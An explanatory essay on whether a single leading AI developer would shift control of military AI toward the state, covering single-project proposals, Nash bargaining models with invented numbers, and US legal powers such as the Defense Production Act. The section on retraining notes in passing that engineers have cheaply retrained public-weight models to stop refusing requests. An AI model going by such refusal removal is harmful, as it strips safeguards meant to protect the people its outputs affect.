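# Would a single leading AI developer give the state control over military AI?

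## What a single AI project is, and who has proposed one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 several companies have one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three have supplied the US military. A company might refuse to let a military use its model without restriction, for example because it does not want the model used to pick targets without a human involved or to sift through citizens' data. At present the military can go to a competitor. If no competitor had a comparable model, the company might be able to hold the military to its conditions, or the government might take control of the company because it decided that it could not leave the only such system in private hands.

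People argued for a single developer of advanced AI long before chatbots were useful to any military, and mostly for reasons other than military use. How their proposals would affect military use depends on how a military obtains a model and what counts as controlling it.

### How a military gets a model

The state usually signs a contract, like any other large customer. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, makes the model available on a network cleared for secret material, and a usage policy sets out what the state may do with the model.

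The agreement that OpenAI reached with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 has most of the usual parts. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, described a contract that allows use "for all lawful purposes". This is a version of the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon demands, under which the law alone limits what the military does with a model. The contract also cites existing laws and department policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Then there are technical limits. OpenAI said it would run a classifier, a program that screens what users type and refuses requests that cross the company's red lines, and that it might also train the model further so that it does not easily comply with such requests. A contract term that forbids a use and a built-in limit that blocks it are both use restrictions, and a developer can have one without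 the other. According to Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, Anthropic had relied mainly on its usage policy, because the versions of its model on classified networks had some of the ordinary safeguards removed. (Mulligan was describing a competitor.)

Control over military AI can therefore mean deciding who gets access to a model, which uses are allowed, or whether anyone builds the model at all. A company may have one of these powers and lack another. In an exchange reproduced by SoylentNews, a developer asked Mulligan whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system at least as good as people at all mental work) if it built one. Mulligan said no, claiming control over access: "We control which models we deploy." OpenAI has much less say over use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told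 employees in March that operational decisions lie entirely with the military, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026).

It is even harder for one company to decide whether to build a model at all when others are close behind. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 so that it will delay a potentially catastrophic model only while it believes it has a significant lead.

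### Three routes to one developer

A sole developer is the only organisation, private or public, that has a frontier model. In a single project, one organisation does all the frontier development in a country or an alliance. That organisation is not necessarily a sole developer, because a single American project might still have Chinese rivals, although the Pentagon could hardly buy from them.

One company might pull ahead of the others, but this had not happened by June 2026, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, described the leading products as fairly interchangeable and put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build their successors, could open a gap. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby explained the reasoning in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The AI Trilemma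 + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. By this reasoning, once a model can write all the code for the next one, and that one for the one after, the leader's capabilities rise too fast for anyone to catch up. Mallaby doesn't believe that this would decide the race, because an army or a company that wants to use the best model still needs data centres and electricity, and still has to settle internal arguments about safety and liability.

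If a company pulled far enough ahead, it would hold the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The company would choose its customers and write its own use restrictions, and the state could override it only with whatever powers the law provides.

A government could also merge the existing developers, which is what "centralisation" means here. Who controls the model then depends on the terms of the merger. The state might own the merged organisation, appoint its directors, or leave it as a private company with the state as a very large customer. The last arrangement could leave the military worse off, because it would still depend on a private supplier with a usage policy but would have no other developer to turn to.

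The state could also build a frontier model itself. A public agency would then hold the weights, and limits on use would come from statutes and orders instead of a contract. The state would control the model by definition, but the military might not, since a civilian agency could refuse the armed forces just as a company could. The United States has no such project at present. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched in November 2025, has been compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. But according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, its purpose is to build an AI platform for scientific research, with the Energy Department, 17 national laboratories and industry taking part. As described there, the programme does not take frontier development away from the companies.

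### Hassabis and the singleton

The idea of a single AI lab dates back to the start of the modern AI industry. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and now leads Google's AI work. In *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography of Hassabis, Mallaby reports that he hoped for a "singleton", one group of elite scientists who would build safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre. Hassabis himself drew the nuclear parallel. At a launch event for the book in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled Hassabis's delight that DeepMind's first office stood beside the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

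Hassabis's singleton plan was meant to allow caution. As Mallaby explained in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, a lab with no competitors could go slowly and test each system two or three times before releasing it. Military use came into the plan only as something to prevent. When DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that its AI would never serve military purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* notes that this pledge no longer stands. Anyone who cites the singleton plan in favour of state control over military AI therefore has to supply their own argument connecting the two.

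The plan depended on everyone else staying out of the field, but rivals entered it. Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind and failed, partly because he had no serious computing power to offer. In 2015 he and Altman founded OpenAI as a rival, saying that AI should belong to humanity rather than to a profit-making company like Google. DeepMind was well ahead and stayed fairly relaxed for another seven years, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis told Mallaby "this is war" when Mallaby visited just afterwards.

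When AI labs compete, no single lab can change the outcome by restraining itself. Mallaby said that Google could close all its AI work tomorrow on safety grounds and there would still be plenty of AI progress the day after. Axios made the corresponding point about the Pentagon in March 2026, writing that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. It seems that a sole developer would regain the power both to slow down and to turn a customer away. Mallaby claims only the power to slow down, and the extension to military customers is an inference.

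Hassabis has since looked for other arrangements. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk about "Project Mario", a secret three-year negotiation over giving an independent board the final say on how Google released AI. It failed because Google would not let outsiders make decisions about its technology. Hassabis has also long advocated a multilateral governing body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. His latest proposal, reported in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, is designed for a field with several developers. An American standards body, funded largely by industry, would test models from any number of "Frontier Labs" before release.

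### Government projects

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. The first key recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which gives orders for them priority over other orders. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

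Despite its name, the programme would contract with AI companies rather than merge them. The recommendation refers to companies in the plural, and commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch. Kuiken added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the United States government had the capability than China's. That answer concerns which country develops AGI first and leaves open whether a contractor could attach conditions to what it sells. A Pentagon that paid for the work might well expect no conditions, but the Commission did not say so. The idea has also slipped down the Commission's agenda. The next year's top recommendation was a new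 federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

Altman raised the idea in a single remark while answering questions on the social network X, the weekend after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. Many of the questions, he said, touched on whether the government should nationalise AI. "It has seemed to me for a long time," he wrote, that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Kahn also quotes him as saying he was terrified of a world where AI companies act as if they had more power than the government, and equally of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reads his answers as a belief that elected governments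 outrank private companies. Yet in the same session Altman promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, since it would violate the Constitution. He never said that a government project should be the only one, or that the military should run it.

Barnett and Scher (2025) give the fullest description of a state-led single project, though they oppose it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, they describe a "US National Project" in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They think this would allow safeguards to be applied in one place and leave fewer dangerous systems in circulation. They rate the risk of misuse by rogue actors as low, but the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of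 a lasting authoritarian regime as high. They leave open, as a research question, how the project would absorb other developers at home or abroad.

Others have called for state ownership of the existing AI industry. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. The follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), describes the industry as a dangerous enterprise "embedding itself within the Security State". Nationalisation would transfer the technology from its owners to the government that the security state is part of. As an owner, the government could normally set terms that it can't set as a customer, so military control would probably grow.

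### Two opposed predictions

None of these proposals includes the claim that having a single developer would settle who decides on military use. Alex Karp, who heads the defence contractor Palantir, came closest to connecting the two. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, he warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also spurned the military, the government would nationalise its technology. Karp was talking about refusal by a whole industry. If there were only one developer, its refusal alone would amount to that, so his warning would arguably apply with more force.

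In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith put it to Mallaby that the dangers of AI and the competition with China made it inevitable that the US government would get control of the technology, whatever the legal mechanism. Mallaby called this "broadly true", adding that control might take the form of regulation. Both were speaking of a world with several labs. If they are right about that world, the government seems unlikely to be more relaxed about a sole leading developer, so it would end up dictating terms to that company.

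Cotra, by contrast, argues that militaries will eventually depend wholly on AI to defend themselves against other militaries' AI, and that the leading company could gain unprecedented power. Although she does not use this example, her argument implies that in a procurement dispute the company would dictate terms to the state, because a military whose defences run on one firm's model is in no position to cancel the contract.

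The two predictions rest on different facts about a sole developer, and both facts could be true. A single company may be easier for a state to control, since there is only one board to pressure and one set of weights to secure. It may also be harder for a military to replace. The Pentagon could no longer use its usual threat of buying from someone else, though the US government would still have the power to compel the company.

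## How the number of suppliers changes the bargain with the military

A buyer's threat to go elsewhere is only as strong as what the other seller can supply. That alternative is the buyer's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Economists have worked out in some detail how outside options affect the terms of a deal. Their theory applies fairly directly to a military and a developer that disagree about use restrictions, though it fits a government less well than an ordinary buyer because a government can do more than refuse the deal.

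### Nash's solution

The standard theory of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considered two people who can both gain by working together in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. One of his examples was bilateral monopoly, in which a single seller faces a single buyer. He assumed that both parties are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants.

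Nash then placed three conditions on the outcome. There should be no other available deal that both parties would prefer. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway should change nothing. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. He proved that only one rule satisfies all of these: the parties choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one, the quantity to maximise is

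(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

This is the Nash product. (Nash himself set both d's at zero, which he could do because a utility scale has no natural zero point.)

If the parties can pay each other, they pick the arrangement with the largest combined gain and then split that gain equally. Suppose that a model is worth V to the military and costs the developer nothing extra to supply. The Nash product is then largest at a price of

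(V − d_M + d_D) / 2

where d_M is the military's outside option and d_D the developer's. Each point added to the military's outside option takes half a point off the price, and each point added to the developer's puts half a point on. A model worth 100 would sell for 2.5 if the military could get 95 elsewhere and the developer had no other use for the model. If the military could get only 40 elsewhere, the price would be 30.

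A developer can take its share of the gains from a deal as use restrictions instead of money, but it won't always want to. Suppose the military would pay up to 20 to have a restriction lifted, and the developer would accept anything above 5 to lift it. Both then do better if the military pays a price between the two and the restriction is lifted. A sole developer can negotiate better terms, but it will keep a restriction only if it values it more than the military values having it lifted, or if it refuses to lift it at any price.

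### When an outside option matters

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the haggling itself, which Nash did not. The parties take turns making offers, and both lose something from delay. In this model, an outside option has no effect unless it is better than what the party would get by continuing to bargain. Two equally patient parties who divide 100, with little time between offers, get about 50 each. An outside option worth 40 doesn't help its holder, because nobody believes that the holder would give up 50 to take it. If the option is worth 95, its holder gets 95.

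In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this prediction against the usual method, which treats outside options as the d's in Nash's formula, and they report that the prediction performed well in comparison. For a military, this would mean that a second-best supplier far behind the leader gives it almost no leverage, while one close behind lets it capture nearly all the gains from the deal.

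The two approaches are compatible. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. The d's should represent what each party gets while bargaining continues. If a military keeps running an older model during the talks, it does benefit from having that model, and Nash's formula is then the better guide.

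### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A leading developer offers the military its model with a use restriction. The model is worth 80 to the military with the restriction and would be worth 100 without it. A rival sells an unrestricted model worth 95. If there were no rival, the military's next best choice would be worth 40. Prices are the same throughout.

If the rival is in the market, the military switches to it, because the rival's offer is worth 95 to the military and the developer's restricted offer is worth 80. The developer could keep its customer only by loosening the restriction or by cutting its price by more than 15. Without the rival, the military accepts the restriction, because its best alternative is worth only 40.

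In early 2026, it was realistic to assume that the leading developer would have a close rival. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) found little difference between the best models, as did Cotra a few months later. To strengthen the military's position, the rival also has to accept the military's terms. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" before OpenAI did, but its model, Grok, was not seen as a full alternative to Anthropic's Claude. So the military's position depends less on the number of suppliers than on the quality of the best one willing to accept its terms.

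Now suppose that the state can also use compulsion, meaning legal or economic force in place of purchase. An attempt costs 10 and succeeds with probability p, which depends largely on the government's legal powers. Success gives the military the unrestricted model. Failure leaves it with the best option it had before. Against a sole developer, an attempt is worth on average

100p + 80(1 − p) − 10 = 70 + 20p

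Compulsion gives the military more than the 80 it already has if 20p exceeds 10, which means p must be above 0.5. With the rival available, the military already has 95. Compulsion could then add at most 5, which is less than the 10 the military would lose by using it, so it is never worthwhile.

A failed attempt might leave the military worse off. Developers rely on their staff's tacit knowledge, which does not transfer with the files, and staff who object to a takeover can resign. If a failed attempt drives away enough of them to leave the military with 40, compulsion is worthwhile only when 60p exceeds 50, which raises the threshold for p to about 0.83.

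The threshold also depends on how much the developer asks for. If a sole developer refused to supply the military at all, it would leave the military with 40. Compulsion could then add 60, and would be worthwhile once p exceeded one in six.

| Situation | Best option without force | Position after a failed attempt | Force pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival available | 95 | 95 | never |
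| Sole developer, restricted model on offer | 80 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Same, but staff leave after a failed attempt | 80 | 40 | 0.83 |
| Sole developer refuses any supply | 40 | 40 | 0.17 |

A mild restriction is much safer for the developer. If the military loses less than 10 from the restriction, using force would leave it worse off even if force were certain to work.

The state may also get better terms without compelling the developer, because the developer can make the same calculation. In the second row of the table, with p at 0.7, compulsion is worth 84 to the military on average. A sole developer that wants to avoid compulsion has to relax the restriction until the restricted model is worth at least 84 to the military.

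When only one company can supply the AI, its refusal carries more weight because the military has no alternative, but the state also has more reason to compel it. A rival makes the company's product less necessary, which protects the company from compulsion but leaves it unable to insist on its terms.

### Sunk investments

The example does not fit well with the events of February 2026, when the Pentagon had several suppliers and threatened force anyway. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) quotes Altman objecting to the Pentagon "threatening DPA against these companies". The DPA is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders. The example implies that force is never worthwhile when a rival is available, so it does not explain the Pentagon's threat.

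Part of the answer is that the rivals weren't ready. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, and that a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Economists call it hold-up when one party has made an investment it can't recover, such as building its systems around one supplier's product, and the other can use that to press for better terms. In the example, if switching costs the military more than 15, the rival's 95 falls below 80 and the military stays. A company with competitors can therefore be in a position like a sole developer's for as long as the switch takes.

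The example leaves out another benefit of compulsion, which is the precedent it sets for other suppliers. Three other labs were negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, and one of those involved told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. That precedent could make compulsion worthwhile even when the gain from the one company is small.

Hold-up can also work against the developer. Once a company has paid to train a frontier model, the state can demand terms that the company would not have accepted beforehand. A developer that expects this may invest less or keep its best systems out of classified work. The military would then get less than the 100 in the example, because the model would be weaker, and the loss would not show up in any single negotiation.

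### The state as lawmaker

In Nash's first paper, neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. That describes a shopkeeper and a customer, but a government can harm a company that turns it down. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. In the price formula, a threat lowers the developer's outside option, so if the state can reduce that option by 30, the price falls by 15.

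A threat works only if the other party believes it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein treat a threat as empty unless the party making it would want to carry it out. The Pentagon could believably threaten Anthropic with a supply-chain-risk designation, a US finding that bars a supplier's products from defence contracts on security grounds, because OpenAI and Google could replace it. Designating a sole developer would leave the military and its contractors with the option worth 40, so the state would have to threaten to take the model rather than to stop buying it.

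A developer's limits on how its AI is used are ordinary contract terms. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) compares them to limits on using a product in certain countries or industries, and notes that a buyer who dislikes such terms can look for another contract. But a state can also rule out these terms in advance. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable government use rights, and concludes that the government is choosing its vendors and setting the terms of their participation. When there are several vendors, this kind of rule works because at least one of them will probably sign. If a sole developer declined, the government would have to make an exception or compel it to comply.

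The Takshashila Institution's *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026), from an Indian think tank, gives two reasons why Anthropic would eventually yield. It would lose a lucrative government market while OpenAI and xAI kept theirs, and no private American company can dictate terms for long to a state with a monopoly on force. The first reason depends on rivals, so it would be much weaker for a sole developer, because the government would have no other supplier. The second would apply to a sole developer just as much, and probably more.

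### Waiting for a rival, or paying for one

A military that faces a sole developer can sign a short contract, use the restricted model, which is worth 80 to it, and switch when a competitor offers one worth 95. If these are yearly values, the military would pay up to 15 a year to help create that competitor. It would get nothing for the money until the competitor arrived, so paying is attractive only if the first developer's lead is likely to be short.

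*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that militaries prepare for such a switch by building systems that let them replace the model. It argues that a state whose system runs on an outside supplier's model may stay dependent on that supplier's continued acceptance of the state's policies. Replaceability is a good remedy for hold-up because it makes switching easier. It helps little against a sole developer, because the military's only replacement would be the option worth 40.

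Patience also affects how the parties split the gain while they wait. In the alternating-offers model, with offers close together, the developer's share is

r_M / (r_M + r_D)

where r_M and r_D are the rates at which the military and the developer discount the future. If delay hurts the military twice as much as it hurts the developer, the developer gets two-thirds. A military in a hurry to adopt AI before its adversaries do is not patient, and Axios described the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as in just such a hurry. A developer with large bills for computing may not be patient either, unless other customers are paying them.

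### Civilian customers

A sole developer and a military would not be a true bilateral monopoly, because the developer would also sell to companies and to the public. With that income, it could afford to refuse the military, and refusing may even be profitable. Truthdig's *When AI Goes to War* reports that on the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300 per cent over the previous day, and Anthropic passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store for the first time.

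One weekend of app downloads is weak evidence about revenue. The reaction also depended on there being a competitor, since people who disliked OpenAI's decision could switch to Claude. If there were only one developer, customers who objected could only stop using its product, so it would risk less public anger by giving the military what it wanted. It would also gain fewer new customers by refusing.

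A developer's civilian business also gives the state something to threaten. Axios reported that the Pentagon wanted to make its vendors stop using Anthropic's products. A company with no civilian sales would have had less to lose from such a ban.

### Promises about future use

Nash's 1953 paper assumes that the parties can enforce any agreement they make. A use restriction is a promise about what a military will do later, often in secret, and the developer may not be able to find out whether the military has kept it. One of Axios' sources doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model, but another said it could. If the military expects to ignore the restriction without being caught, the restricted model is worth nearly 100 to it rather than 80. The military would then agree to the restriction readily, but the developer would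 gain very little from that agreement.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes several ways around the problem. ("Department of War" is the Pentagon's current name for itself.) The company screens requests with its classifier, runs the model on its own cloud service instead of handing over a copy, and has some engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI also says it can end the contract if the government breaks it.

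Cutting off the military for breaking its word is a more effective remedy when the developer has no rivals. If the military can get a payoff of 95 from a rival's model, it loses nothing when it is cut off from a restricted one. If there is only one developer, being cut off reduces the military's payoff from 80 to 40, which gives it a good reason to keep its word as long as the developer still controls the model. Once the state has a copy of the weights and people who can run it, it can keep using the model after the contract ends. A sole developer would therefore have strong reasons to keep providing the model through the cloud, and the state would have equally strong reasons to ask for a copy.

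OpenAI also says that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not widen what the military may do. But the autonomous weapons clause that OpenAI published applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" and doesn't specify a date, so lawyers could argue about whether later changes count. A contract can't cover every future case, and the party with better alternatives to the deal will usually have more bargaining power when a new one comes up.

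### Common terms among rivals

Several developers could get much of a sole developer's bargaining power over use restrictions if they all insisted on the same ones. In the example, if the rival imposes the same restriction and its model falls from 95 to 75, the military chooses between 80, 75 and 40, and it accepts the restriction. The companies would still compete on price and quality. The state would again have a reason to use force, since the military's best option would again be 80, but persuading one good developer to drop the restriction would be easier than fighting the whole industry.

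In February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). More than 200 people had signed when Axios reported on it, and Fortune (2026) later put the number at nearly 900. Altman told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, and OPB wrote that this could complicate the Pentagon's search for a replacement for Anthropic. A commentator in Just Security warned that a company that undercut Anthropic would destroy what credibility the industry's safety commitments still had.

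The common front did not last. The labs' shared red lines had not committed any of them to turning down a contract, and OpenAI signed one within hours of the president's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, so in a sense it did seek common terms, but only ones the Pentagon had already accepted. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, State Department official Jeremy Lewin said that OpenAI and xAI had both taken a compromise that Anthropic had turned down.

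### The antitrust obstacle

A firmer commitment between the companies might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn some kinds "per se", meaning without hearing any justification.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a boycott in which the customer was a government. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, agreed in 1983 to take no new cases until the city paid them more. Officials soon feared that the criminal courts were about to collapse, and the city raised the fees within two weeks of the boycott's start. The Court held that the boycott was illegal per se and that its social purpose was no defence. The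 Constitution had protected an earlier civil rights boycott, but the Court distinguished that case because the lawyers wanted an economic advantage for themselves.

AI companies that jointly refused unrestricted military use would have a better case than the lawyers, because they would not be asking for more money. But they would still be competitors agreeing on terms of sale, and arguing that the terms made everyone safer might not help them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The paper is about a joint pause in AI development, which limits output more directly than a use restriction does, but its distinction between acting alone and acting jointly applies to both. A company that restrains itself on its own is legally safe, while features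 that make a joint commitment reliable, such as verification and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement.

Even public statements carry some antitrust risk. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and another developer over an alleged agreement to slow down AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports and cites no leaked documents. A plaintiff could base a similar suit on executives' statements about shared red lines, though it might not succeed.

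An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, antitrust officials have told the companies that existing law leaves room for genuine cooperation on safety, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Most of the antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Labs that wanted to bargain as a group over military contracts could seek some assurance in advance from the Justice Department, but it belongs to the same executive branch as their customer, the Pentagon.

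Felstead's preferred way to arrange a pause is a statute, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Congress could likewise require companies to refuse certain military uses of AI, but it would hardly need to, because it could directly forbid the military to use AI in those ways.

A sole developer would not have this problem, because section 1 applies only to agreements and a single company can refuse on its own. Centralisation would likewise let one organisation choose the terms, without an agreement between former rivals.

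## What a government can force a developer to do

The worked example used p for the chance that compulsion would succeed. That chance depends heavily on what the government demands. It could demand that a developer deliver an existing model, remove a use restriction from the contract, or retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests. The hardest thing to compel would be the continued production of new frontier models for a customer the developer would rather not serve, and no court order can make a research team do good work. American law is fairly clear about delivery but becomes less clear as the demands go further.

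### Priority orders and allocation

The government's main tool is Title I of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers it gives the president. The first is to make a company fill defence orders ahead of its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software, and Rozenshtein, a law professor, treats it as settled. It would give the military priority access to a model the developer already sells. The second is to make a company accept a contract, and to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks appropriate. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. It has barely used the allocation power since, so nobody knows exactly how far it extends.

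To justify using the Defense Production Act, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that there is no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would be awkward to claim when several companies have comparable models and at least one will sell on the Pentagon's terms, but much easier if there were only one developer, so a sole developer is more exposed to the Act. A House bill would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. But a president can declare a national emergency alone, so the change might not protect a developer much.

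Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and a lapse in October and November 2025. The current extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) says the president signed it on 2 September as part of a stopgap spending bill. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new "rated" contracts, which carry priority, but can arguably still place orders under some old ones.

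So far the government has used the Act on AI developers mainly to collect information. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes a Biden administration rule that made developers report their safety tests. That rule relied on Title VII, which is much milder than Title I. In February 2026 officials threatened to invoke the Act to use Anthropic's software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). By the end of that week, Lawfare reported, they had apparently dropped the idea and chosen a supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban instead.

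### Removing a restriction from the contract

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted to remove the contractual limits on Claude without changing the model itself. Whether Title I covers this depends on whether Claude without the limits is the same product. The government would argue that it is, since the weights and capabilities are identical and only the terms differ. It could then rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president sees fit. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted version to anyone.

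The Act's regulations give Anthropic some help. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply what was ordered. But the Commerce Department can override both grounds. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

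A company can also reject an order for an item that it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A developer that kept its most capable model in-house to speed up its own research might be able to rely on this, again unless the Commerce Department overrode it. This ground for rejection could matter a good deal to a sole developer, because it can delay selling its best model without losing customers to close rivals.

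### Retraining the model

Suppose the military gets the model without contractual limits, but the model refuses to help choose targets. Removing the refusal means changing the weights, which looks much more like ordering a new product. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers new products. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that some agencies believe it does. He doubts it, because Congress ought to have said so clearly and didn't.

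The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which might cover retraining. But the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine makes courts sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from an ambiguous law. The Court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of the administration's emergency tariffs.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in other laws. The Defense Production Act gives an express power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. A developer could also object under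 the First Amendment. If training involves editorial choices, an order to remove a model's refusals might force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe the Pentagon's February threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture, not just change contract terms. They call it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. Even a company with a strong case would probably obey an order under the Act and immediately sue, because disobeying is a crime. A judge deciding whether to suspend the order would find the government's claim of urgent need more convincing if no other company could supply the model.

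A government that held the weights might not need the developer's help with retraining. Outside engineers have retrained models with public weights to stop refusing requests, often cheaply. But developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI normally sell access to their best models and keep the weights, so an order to hand over the weights would also be an order for something they don't supply.

### Designations and export controls

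A supply-chain-risk designation can't force a developer to supply anything, but it makes refusal expensive. The government can base a designation on either 10 U.S.C. 3252 or the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes section 3252 as covering the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or add unwanted functions to it. A California court blocked Anthropic's designation under section 3252, while a federal appeals court upheld the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. As National Law Review explains, the appeals court held that a supplier's limits on use can count as a supply-chain risk even if the supplier has no hostile intent. The ruling could therefore apply to any American developer with a usage policy.

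A designation is a weak threat against a sole developer because the military can't replace that developer. The government would also struggle to combine a designation with a compulsory order. As Rozenshtein notes, it would have to call the company a security risk while claiming that its product was essential.

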